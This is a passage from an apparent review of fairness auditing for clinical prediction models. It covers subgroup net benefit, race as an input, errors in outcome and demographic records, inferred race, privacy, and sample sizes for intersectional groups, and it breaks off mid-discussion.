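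Even a faultless model can produce a larger gap in net benefit than this. In *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (2024), Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups, with a prevalence of 7% in the first and 13% in the second. They tested the same formula that had generated the outcomes. It was perfectly calibrated and had an AUC of 0.68 in both groups, but at a threshold of 10% its net benefit was 0.01 in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

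Requiring equal net benefit would therefore be a mistake, since a hospital might be able to comply only by doing less for the sicker group. An auditor would do better to ask whether the model does more good in each group than flagging nobody or flagging everybody, and whether an available alternative, such as a recalibrated version, would do more for one group without harming another. If such an alternative exists, the developer has little excuse for not using it.

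### Subgroup net benefit in UK Biobank

Ordinary net benefit has a flaw when an auditor compares groups. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although doing nothing hurts a group with more disease more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by including the health that each group starts with:

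subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

The new term λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it fully cures the patients the model correctly flags. A group in which nobody has the outcome scores 1. If λ is 0.5, the first group in the earlier table rises from 900 to 930 per 1,000 and the second from 950 to 959. The gap shrinks from 50 to 29, so the model makes the groups' health more equal even though it benefits them very unequally.

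The study applied this measure to UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. It used the records of 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years. People with a risk above 15% would be referred to a diet and exercise programme, which the researchers assumed would reduce diabetes by 58%, as in an earlier trial. The researchers compared a regression model that used ethnicity, one that left it out, and a separate model for each ethnic group. The results below are for the model that used ethnicity.

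| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| Model that uses ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |
| Gain | 55 | 25 | 11 | 7 |

The model helped every group, and it helped Asian people most because they had the most diabetes to prevent. It would narrow the gap between Asian and White people by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66), which is only about a ninth of the original gap of 421 per 10,000.

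Leaving out ethnicity reduced the benefit for Asian people by 32 per 10,000, more than half of their gain. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated their risk and missed people who would have qualified for the programme. The separate models did about as well as the single model that used ethnicity.

A second test predicted six-year lung cancer risk in 480,488 people and compared results across five levels of deprivation. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, the gain was 5 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth and about 1 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth. Including deprivation in the model made no meaningful difference here.

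Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also examined the case where a health service can scan only 3% of people. The service can lower the threshold for the most deprived fifth and raise it for everyone else. Across the efficient choices of thresholds, the most deprived fifth's score varied by 4.2 per 10,000 and the whole population's by only 0.8. Many health services would probably accept a small loss overall for a larger gain in the most deprived fifth, but no formula can determine whether they should.

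The researchers calculated all these benefits without referring or scanning anyone, and they assumed that treatment works equally well in every ethnic group. Only 1.6% of the people in the diabetes analysis were Black and 2.1% were Asian, so the estimates for these groups are less certain than those for White people. In the study, published in *Epidemiology* in December 2025, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommended that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit.

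The assumption about treatment matters for any audit that combines results across groups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an example with two equally sized groups that share a threshold. Compared with treating everyone, a model loses 17 units of net benefit per 1,000 patients in the first group and gains 23 in the second, so on average it looks better than treating everyone. But treating a sick patient adds 60 points of quality of life in the first group and only 45 in the second. Measured in quality of life, the first group's loss slightly outweighs the second group's gain. Subgroup net benefit does not solve this, because its unit is the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment, which can also vary between groups.

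Other statisticians advise starting with the whole population, because there is often too little data on small groups to support a separate conclusion. This is a sensible way to decide whether a model works at all, but a fairness audit has to examine the groups separately, however uncertain the results.

### Training a model for equal error rates

Developers can build fairness into a model by penalising unequal performance during training. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether this benefits patients more. They used American insurance records to predict ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke in people aged 40 to 75, and measured the net benefit of prescribing statins at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, taken from the guideline then in force. They assumed that a statin reduces everyone's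 risk by 27.5%.

The first experiment compared ordinary training on all patients with training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in accuracy between groups, and focusing on the group with the worst results. The groups were defined by race and ethnicity, sex, combinations of these, and illnesses such as diabetes. No alternative consistently beat ordinary training. A few produced small gains for some groups, but only because they were better calibrated near the threshold.

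A hospital can get the same gains more simply by moving the threshold. If a model overestimates risk, so that patients with a score of 10% have a true risk of 7.5%, a doctor who wants to treat patients whose risk is at least 7.5% should treat those with scores of 10% or more. After Pfohl and colleagues adjusted the thresholds in this way, no alternative to ordinary training gave any group more net benefit.

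The second experiment penalised violations of equalized odds. A mild penalty did little harm and improved calibration. As the penalty grew stronger, the groups' error rates converged, but AUC fell in every racial and ethnic group, and net benefit eventually fell too. The model had moved everyone's predicted risk towards the average, overstating the risk of healthy patients and understating that of sick ones. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit but made the error rates unequal again.

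This is good evidence against training models for equal error rates, provided that the outcome is recorded equally well in each group and the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold. The researchers state both conditions and also warn that calibration can hide poor predictions for one group. An auditor who checks only calibration and net benefit would need a better model for comparison to see what that group is missing.

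### The levelling-down objection

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods work by making some or all groups worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a model catches 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another. A developer who cannot improve the 70% can still equalise sensitivity by raising the first group's threshold until the model catches only 70% of that group's cancers. The model then misses 20 more people out of every 100 with cancer in the first group, and nobody in the second group is better off.

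Similarly, in the UK Biobank study, an auditor who looked only at the gap between Asian and White people would have approved a policy of referring a random 5% of people to the diabetes programme. The policy narrowed the gap by 25 per 10,000 but left both groups worse off than referring nobody.

Many egalitarians value both equality and welfare, so defenders of parity can reply that levelling down improves equality but is wrong overall because it reduces welfare too much. Gustafsson (2020) responds in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* that, on one way of measuring inequality, the objection still leaves equality with very little weight. Other defenders hold that inequality matters because of the unjust treatment that produces it, so a demand for equal treatment need not imply that equal outcomes are better in themselves. That may be right,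 but it is hard to see how a missed cancer in one group makes up for injustice to another.

A more practical reply is that some treatments are scarce. If a clinic has 100 places, raising one group's threshold frees places for the other, so somebody gains. The objection is much weaker here than for a statin, which a doctor can prescribe to one patient without withholding it from another.

Mittelstadt and his co-authors accept that comparing error rates helps find problems and that levelling down might sometimes be justified. They object to treating a smaller gap as success without reporting which groups' results got worse and by how much. Their alternative is a minimum standard for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%, which a developer can meet only by improving the model's results for the worst-served group. This is a better rule for a regulator than a maximum gap, but a model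 could meet it by flagging everyone. The regulator should therefore also require that a model do more good in each group than flagging everyone or no one.

### Race as an input

In the UK Biobank study, using ethnicity as an input increased the benefit to Asian people. But many doctors and professional societies want developers to remove race from clinical models. The GUIDE recommendations are the most detailed attempt to reach agreement. A panel of 14 experts in medicine, statistics, law, ethics and other fields met five times between November 2020 and November 2021. They approved 31 statements, each backed by at least 75% of the members who voted. Two focus groups of patients also gave their views.

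The panel started from the premise that race is a social category and not a biological cause of disease. It can still predict disease, because it correlates with racism, poverty, environment and other causes that medical records capture badly. Ladin and colleagues list three possible harms of using it:

- It breaks the principle that institutions should not treat people differently by race.
- It may encourage the false belief that races differ biologically.
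- It may weaken patients' trust, although the panel knew of no direct evidence of this.

The main argument for using race is that people with the same risk should get the same care. A model without race cannot ensure this if Black and White patients with the same test results differ in risk.

GUIDE's advice depends on the decision a model is used for. When a doctor and patient are weighing a treatment that could help or harm, such as a prostate biopsy, the patient mainly needs an accurate estimate. The panel would allow race in such a model only if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to change some decisions, and not explained by other information the developer could obtain. When a model is used to ration something patients want, such as an organ or a scarce drug, a patient gains from a higher priority whether or not the estimate is accurate. The panel would then decide whether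 to include race mainly by whether it reduces disparities, and it wants hospitals to continuously audit such models for fairness. In both cases, hospitals should tell patients that the model uses race.

These rules make clear what to consider, but not how much accuracy justifies using race. The panel left that open because the answer may differ between clinical decisions. The panel also describes its advice as specific to the United States.

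### What happens when developers remove race

Ladin and colleagues report results for a model of diabetes risk in 1.1 million Americans with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range). Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would make up 51% of that group under a model that includes race and 31% under a model that omits it. The places Black patients lost would go to patients at lower risk.

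*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) examines screening for diabetes. If the risk model left out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a screening whose drawbacks were likely to outweigh its benefits.

These percentages count changed decisions, many of which matter little. The patients affected tend to have a risk close to the threshold, where the benefit of acting barely exceeds the harm. At a threshold of 10%, failing to flag 100 patients with a true risk of 12% is about as harmful as losing two correct flags. If their true risk is 40%, it is as harmful as losing 33. GUIDE cites research that found only modest clinical benefit from including race even when it made predictions much more accurate, and accepts that doctors may often prefer a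 model without it. This argument is weaker for rationing, where losing a place can matter a great deal.

The best-known removal concerns kidney function, which laboratories estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 2009, a widely used American equation raised the estimate by 16% for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level. The adjustment made Black patients look healthier, which could delay specialist care or a transplant. In the United States, patients generally start to build up waiting time for a kidney when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21, so they could not yet start building up that time.

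In 2021, a national task force recommended a new equation without race. Its developers, Lesley Inker and colleagues, compared both equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in everyone else. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. The error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for other patients grew.

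Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision, as GUIDE's distinction would suggest. A low estimate helps a Black patient who needs to join the transplant list, but it may lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. GUIDE criticizes developers who removed race from existing equations for not always publishing calibration for each racial group, which left doctors unable to see such effects.

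Better measurement can sometimes avoid the choice. Inker and colleagues also tested an equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, and leaves out race. It was more accurate than the new creatinine equation, with smaller differences between Black patients and others. The test costs more than creatinine alone, but it measures something about the patient's kidneys, whereas race was only a proxy for what the laboratory had not measured.

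## Flaws in the outcomes and demographic records an audit relies on

Nearly every fairness measure requires knowing whether each patient had the outcome and which group the patient belongs to. Auditors usually take both from health records. If these records are wrong more often for some groups than for others, an audit can miss a real gap or report one that does not exist.

### Cases that nobody diagnosed

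A record shows a disease only if someone looked for it and wrote down the result. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, point out that records therefore reflect people's past access to care. In poorer countries, for example, doctors often miss diabetes and kidney disease or record them only at an advanced stage.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed all 100 cases in group A but only 50 in group B. The model flags 80 of the cases in group A and 40 of the 50 diagnosed cases in group B. It flags only 10 of the 50 undiagnosed cases in group B, because those patients have had fewer tests and their records contain fewer warning signs.

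| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| False alarms | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10.5% | 10% |
| PPV | 47% | 29% | 36% |

The auditor sees only the first two columns, where the model nearly satisfies equalized odds, but it actually misses half the cases in group B. The lower PPV in group B might raise suspicion, but the auditor would probably attribute it to the lower recorded prevalence.

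*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how differences in testing can bias outcome labels. Many sepsis models define sepsis partly by laboratory results, so a patient whose doctor never ordered the tests counts as not having it. The paper calls a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". Such a difference may be justified if one group is at lower risk, but it becomes "undertesting" when patients at the same risk are less likely to be tested because of their group. A model trained on the resulting labels may underestimate that group's risk, which gives doctors a reason to test its members even less.

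Undertesting does not always make a model worse for the undertested group. Chang and colleagues show that if two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, a model trained on the flawed labels will rank patients equally well in both, because it cannot tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that supports this. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive medical images as negative, trained models on the altered data, and tested them against the correct labels. The underdiagnosed group lost the most accuracy where it was easy to identify from the image, but accuracy did not fall significantly where the group was hard to identify.

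In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresentation did.

Labels can also be wrong for patients whom staff did assess. In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts how urgently patients arriving at a German emergency department need care. A manual check found that about 30% of the recorded urgency levels were wrong. Staff tend to rate children as too urgent, and the model's performance differed most from the average in children and the elderly. Nobody can tell how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the faulty labels. Physical measurements can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, may read too high in people with darker skin.

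### Outcomes that treatment changes

Once clinicians act on a model's alerts, the recorded outcome depends partly on what they did. Suppose 50 patients in each of two groups will deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 40 in each group. In one group, staff respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. In the other, staff ignore the alerts and all 40 patients deteriorate.

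The records will then show that the model caught 20 of 30 cases (67%) in the group that got good care and 40 of 50 (80%) in the group that staff neglected. An auditor would conclude that the model works better for the neglected group.

A model can also look more accurate than it is if doctors stop treating the patients it predicts will die, because the resulting deaths match its predictions. A silent trial avoids both problems but does not remove differences in the ordinary care each group receives.

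### Race as a correction for poor records

A model's inputs may also be less reliable for one group than for another. "No family history of bowel cancer" can mean that no relative had it, that the patient doesn't know, or that nobody asked. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied this in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

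Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than White participants, but they were less likely to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% in White participants but made no difference in Black participants.

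A model that ignores race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues built such a model, and it underestimated risk in Black participants and overestimated it in White participants. They then added race and let the weight of family history differ by race, which improved calibration in both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Ranking barely improved, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

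The study did not check participants' answers against their relatives' medical records, so poor reporting is the likely but unproven explanation. The result held when the researchers changed the definitions of family history and cancer, and when they adjusted for income, education and insurance.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports the common criticism that race corrections generally lack a sound scientific basis. That criticism is weaker here, because the correction accounts for worse information rather than assuming a biological difference. But Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help if the label is biased. In the example of groups A and B, a model given the patient's group would learn that group B has half as much disease and repeat the doctors' mistake.

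### When a gap does not mean unfairness

Even with perfect records, an auditor can misread a gap. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked how the best possible model would perform, one that gives every patient the true risk implied by the inputs. They considered several ways in which groups can differ:

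- One group has more high-risk patients, but patients with the same characteristics face the same risk in both groups.
- Patients with the same characteristics face different risks in the two groups.
- The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- The disease is equally common but looks different, as heart attacks may in women and men.

Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance in any of these cases, so a gap alone is weak evidence of a fault. Roller and colleagues' model of deaths in intensive care may be an example. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. This measure tends to be lower when fewer patients have the outcome, and Black patients died less often than average (9% against 13%). The ordinary AUC differed much less, at 0.89 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients.

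Pfohl and colleagues propose testing whether a difference between groups explains a gap by reweighting the whole population to resemble one group, then comparing the reweighted population with that group. In the earlier readmission example, the false positive rate was 52% in older patients and 24% in younger ones. If an auditor weights all 2,000 patients so that their predicted risks have the same distribution as the older patients' risks, the false positive rate for the whole population also becomes 52%. The older patients' higher predicted risks therefore explain the whole gap. If a gap had remained, the same score would have corresponded to different readmission rates in older and younger patients, and the developer would have had a problem to fix.

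A crude model can pass the test, just as a crude score can be well calibrated. Auditors can weight by patients' characteristics or outcomes instead of their scores, but choosing the right weighting requires assumptions about what causes the disease and how the groups differ. The paper tested the method on simulated data and American census surveys, not on patient data.

The method also assumes that the data are sound. If a patient's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the outcome and the group, a model may be calibrated for each group in the data but miscalibrated in the real population. An auditor cannot detect this from the data without knowing how the selection worked. Reweighting would not reveal the 50 undiagnosed patients in group B either.

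### Missing and mistaken race

The best evidence on racial data in American health records comes from *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026). The study linked the primary care records of 5.86 million people to their answers to the Census Bureau. The health records had no race or ethnicity for 19.3% of them. For 8.0% of the rest, the recorded race or ethnicity differed from their Census Bureau answers.

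Race was missing for 18% of White patients, but for 35% of Asian patients and 39% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Of the people recorded as multiracial in either source, only 0.5% were recorded that way in both. Most of the mismatches came from large practices with no multiracial patients on record, which suggests that some practices did not offer that option.

These errors can change the size of a disparity. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common in Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders than in White patients when race was taken from health records, and 5.5 points more common when it was taken from census answers. Either figure could be wrong, because about 5% of people gave inconsistent answers about their race even on two similar Census Bureau questionnaires. Some people's sense of their own race changes over time, and one member of a household often answers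 for the others.

Smaller studies compare records with what patients or parents report. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, 4,333 parents stated their child's race. Even under the most lenient matching rules, the record was wrong for about one child in five in one health system and one in nine in the other two. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black.

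Random errors in demographic records make disparities look smaller, especially in the smallest groups. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% in Black patients and 80% in everyone else, and a tenth of the patients with the disease are Black. With records of the accuracy described above, an audit would find a gap of 17 points instead of 20. For a group with the same true gap that made up only 1% of the patients, the audit would find a gap of 7 points, because most people recorded as members would belong to other groups.

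Auditors often drop patients whose race is missing or fill in the gaps statistically. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* notes that either approach can introduce bias. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, diabetes was less common among White patients with no recorded race (7.1%) than among those recorded as White (12.4%), so dropping the patients with no recorded race would distort the comparison.

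### Broad categories

A correct demographic record may still be too broad for an audit. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used data from 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department where patients could choose a specific group, such as "Asian – Chinese", or just a broad one. It tested five risk scores for hospital admission, for death or intensive care, and for return visits, and compared the scores' performance across 26 specific groups within four broad ones.

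The performance of the machine-learning scores varied more within the broad groups than between them in nine of the 12 combinations of three outcomes and four measures. Brazilian patients, for instance, had significantly worse results than White patients as a whole for all three outcomes. An audit that compared only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would have missed this.

Some of this variation is the kind Pfohl and colleagues warn about. False positive and false negative rates tended to vary with how common the outcome was in each specific group, so those gaps do not prove that the scores were faulty. But AUC also varied within broad groups, and prevalence did not explain that. The same symptoms and illnesses predicted different risks in different specific groups, which suggests a real weakness in scores that treat everyone alike.

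The study covers one hospital, and only about 20% of its patients named a specific group. Some groups were small, such as the 250 Cuban patients. Movva and colleagues checked that small samples alone did not produce the main result. They sensibly recommend that hospitals record specific groups, although this leaves auditors with fewer patients in each group.

### Race inferred from surname and address

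When race is missing, researchers often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race, then adjusts for where the patient lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

If half the people with a patient's surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in the patient's area, the estimated chance that the patient is Black is 80%.

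The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and address are unrelated. It also tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly White areas. If these people are richer and get better care than other Black patients, an audit based on the estimates will describe the wrong population. Ouyang and colleagues add that the widely used 2010 surname tables combine Asians with Pacific Islanders, so most estimates cannot distinguish the two groups. In their data, Pacific Islanders had the largest share of missing records, which means the method often cannot identify the group for which auditors most need estimates.

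Inferred race can be useful for roughly comparing large groups, but it is poor evidence that a model is fair, because errors in the estimates can hide a gap between groups just as errors in the records do.

### Which groups researchers choose

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% used demographic groups, most often sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socioeconomic groups such as income or type of insurance, 14% used clinical groups and 5% used features of the hospital or its equipment. The review covered one database and only papers that mentioned "bias mitigation", so the percentages are rough.

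The choice of demographic categories often depends on what the dataset contains. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 papers on algorithmic fairness that found 14 different racial classifications, none of which matched the census. They also cite evidence that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

Researchers at Stanford Health Care then interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three predictive tools, including one for readmission, and asked who might be more likely to come to harm. From the answers, they identified 11 groups, mostly defined by social circumstances or illness rather than by protected attributes. Interviews cannot show that a model performs badly for any of these groups, but they are an inexpensive way to decide what to test.

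### Documenting the data

An auditor who did not collect the data may have no way of knowing about these faults. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations to address this. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*).

Eighteen of the recommendations are for people who build datasets. Their documentation should list the groups in the dataset and any that are missing, and state whether patients reported their own attributes or someone else assigned them. It should also report how many entries are recorded as "unknown" or "other", whether data are missing more often for some groups, and whether measurements are less reliable for some groups. The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test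 AI.

With this kind of documentation, an auditor would have known about the clinics with no multiracial patients. But it can only include problems that somebody knows or suspects, and the doctors who failed to diagnose half of group B do not know they missed those cases. The recommendations are also voluntary, although regulators could require them. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist that a dataset passes or fails.

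### Privacy

Auditing by group requires sensitive information about patients. The STANDING Together recommendations ask for data on relevant attributes, but accept totals instead of individual records where disclosure could identify or endanger someone. In some countries, for example, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment.

Group totals protect patients' privacy but are nearly useless for an audit. An auditor who knows only that 3% of patients are gay cannot work out how many of them the model missed, because that requires linked records of each patient's orientation, prediction and outcome. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, note that the design of an evaluation can benefit or harm the people whose data it uses.

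A hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping the records and giving the auditor only the results for each group. In a similar arrangement, the Census Bureau replaced names and Social Security numbers with anonymous keys before Ouyang and colleagues saw the data, and added small random errors to the published counts. However, patients did not individually consent, and random errors matter most for small groups.

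The privacy objection to an internal audit is weak for age, sex and race. Hospitals already record these, so the audit creates little new risk, and patients can suffer if nobody checks the model. The objection is much stronger for sexual orientation or immigration status, because the record itself may be dangerous. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act leaves open whether a hospital should start collecting such data.

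### What an auditor can do

The easiest step is a sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result under different assumptions about the errors. In group B, the model caught 40 of the 50 recorded cases. If there are 50 more cases that nobody diagnosed, the model may have flagged anywhere from none to all of them, so its true sensitivity is between 40% and 90%. If there are only five more, the range is 73% to 82%. An auditor can do the same for missing race data by assigning patients of unknown race to different groups.

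Adding a second outcome measure also helps if its errors have a different cause from the first's. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, used blood tests as well as diagnoses to compare how sick patients were. Some patients never have a blood test, so an auditor might also add deaths or later emergency admissions.

Statistical checks for biased labels are less reliable. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, tries to separate gaps caused by the model from gaps caused by wrong labels. One of its tests alters features that stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions change. When the researchers built a material disparity into the data but deliberately chose the wrong features for the test, the method reported no material disparity in five of six runs. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise treats its checks as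 signs of possible bias, not as estimates of how many labels are wrong.

Chart review, in which clinicians read the full record and decide whether the patient had the condition, gives better labels but is slow. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that a discharge summary can take ten minutes to review and often needs several clinicians. At that rate, 1,000 summaries would take each reviewer about 167 hours.

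One method gets more precise results from a small chart review. Clinicians label the outcome for a sample of patients, which must be random and include enough patients from every group. Within each group, a regression fitted to these labels then uses the model's score and other facts in the record to estimate the outcome for every patient the clinicians did not review. In two real audits, this roughly halved the variance of the results, which is about what doubling the number of reviewed charts would achieve.

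Chart review cannot find a disease that left no trace in the chart. If doctors never tested half of group B, the only direct remedy is to test a random sample of the untested patients. Doing so is reasonable for a blood test but hard to justify for a biopsy.

An auditor should then state which conclusions the records support. For groups A and B, the records show that the model catches 80% of diagnosed cases in each. They support the stronger claim, that sensitivity differs between the groups by no more than ten points, only if doctors have missed at most about 12% of group B's cases. With 7 undiagnosed cases, sensitivity in group B would be at least 40 in 57, or 70%. If nobody knows whether doctors miss 5% or 50% of cases, the audit has not shown that the model is fair to group B, and the auditor should report the result as inconclusive.

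## Why disparities in intersecting groups are hard to measure

An auditor who compares patients on one attribute at a time can miss a failure even when the records are perfect. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised American discrimination law for the same approach in 1989 and named her alternative *intersectionality*. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) summarise her argument that looking at race alone or sex alone fails to capture the harm to people who face several forms of discrimination at once.

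In the earlier example of a model that failed Black women and White men, all four groups were the same size. Suppose instead that 1,000 patients have sepsis, only 100 of them are Black women, and a model flags 800 of the 1,000.

| Flagged, of those with sepsis | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 336 of 400 (84%) | 304 of 400 (76%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Black | 64 of 100 (64%) | 96 of 100 (96%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
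| Both races | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The totals are again equal, but the model now misses 36% of cases among Black women, compared with 24% among White men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their more extreme example, a classifier that selects every Black man and every White woman, and nobody else, picks half of each sex and half of each race but no Black women.

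The largest failures can occur in small groups without showing in the totals. For every total in the table to be 80%, each of the four inner cells must be the same number of patients above or below 80%, in this case 16. Sixteen patients are 4% of the White women but 16% of the Black women.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether gerrymandering happens unintentionally. They trained models on four public datasets about crime, law students, school pupils and income, and forced false positive rates to be equal across groups defined by one attribute. The rates often still differed across combinations of attributes. However, each dataset had only about 400 to 2,050 records, and they measured the gaps on the training data, so some of the gaps might not recur in new data.

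Lett and colleagues built models to predict which emergency patients will need admission, using 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital for adults. The uncorrected model's false negative rate averaged 14.2% across combinations of race and gender. Correcting for race and gender separately lowered the average to 13.2%, and correcting for their combinations lowered it to 12.5%. The differences are modest, but correcting for each attribute separately achieved only a little over half the improvement that correcting for combinations did.

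### Counting the groups

The American civil rights rule covers any combination of its six protected attributes. An auditor should include combinations of fewer than six, such as Black women of any age or disability status. If each attribute had only two values, a group could specify either value or leave the attribute open, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possibilities. One of these leaves every attribute open and contains everybody, so 728 groups remain, of which 2⁶ = 64 specify all six attributes.

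| Attributes specified | Choices of attributes × combinations of values | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 15 × 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 × 8 | 160 |
| 4 | 15 × 16 | 240 |
| 5 | 6 × 32 | 192 |
| 6 | 1 × 64 | 64 |
| Total | | 728 |

La Cava and colleagues give 720 instead, probably by mistake, since that is the number of ways to order six attributes (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The difference doesn't affect their argument.

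Race and national origin need far more than two values each. For a European audit, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations of three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, excluding age. A hospital with 1,000 sepsis cases would average about 16 per group across the 64 groups formed by six two-valued attributes, but fewer than one per group across 2,592.

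### How many patients a comparison needs

La Cava and colleagues divided 198,823 emergency admissions from 2011 to 2019 at the same Boston hospital by sex, race, age and preferred language, a proxy for national origin. This produced 270 four-way groups. They calculated that detecting a difference between prevalences of 20% and 50% takes at least 175 patients per group. Every group defined by one attribute was large enough, but only about 65% of the four-way groups were. Only 20% of the four-way groups were large enough to detect a difference between 40% and 50%.

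La Cava and colleagues' figure of 175 patients per group to compare 20% with 50% looks too high. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, gives about 39. It gives 175 if the 30-point difference is entered as 0.3 standard deviations, but the correct value is about 0.65. If they made this mistake, they also overstated the number needed to compare 40% with 50%, giving 1,570 instead of about 390. More of the four-way groups would then be large enough for these comparisons than the paper reports.

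The calculation also underestimates how many patients a fairness audit needs, because only patients with the outcome count towards an estimate of sensitivity, whereas every patient counts towards an estimate of prevalence. To detect a gap between 70% sensitivity in one group and 80% in another, an auditor needs about 290 patients with the outcome in each group. If 10% of patients have the outcome, that means about 2,900 patients per group. Comparing a small group with everyone else, instead of with another small group, roughly halves the number needed from that group. Even so, a large city hospital would need many years of records to test most four-way groups for a gap of this size, and a small hospital could not do it at all.

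### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, and each group has 30 patients with the outcome. The standard error of each group's measured sensitivity is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 94%.

With 20 such groups, some will be lucky and some unlucky. On average the best group will appear to have a sensitivity of about 92% and the worst about 66%, a gap of roughly 27 points in a model that treats them all identically. The expected gap shrinks as the groups get larger and grows as their number increases:

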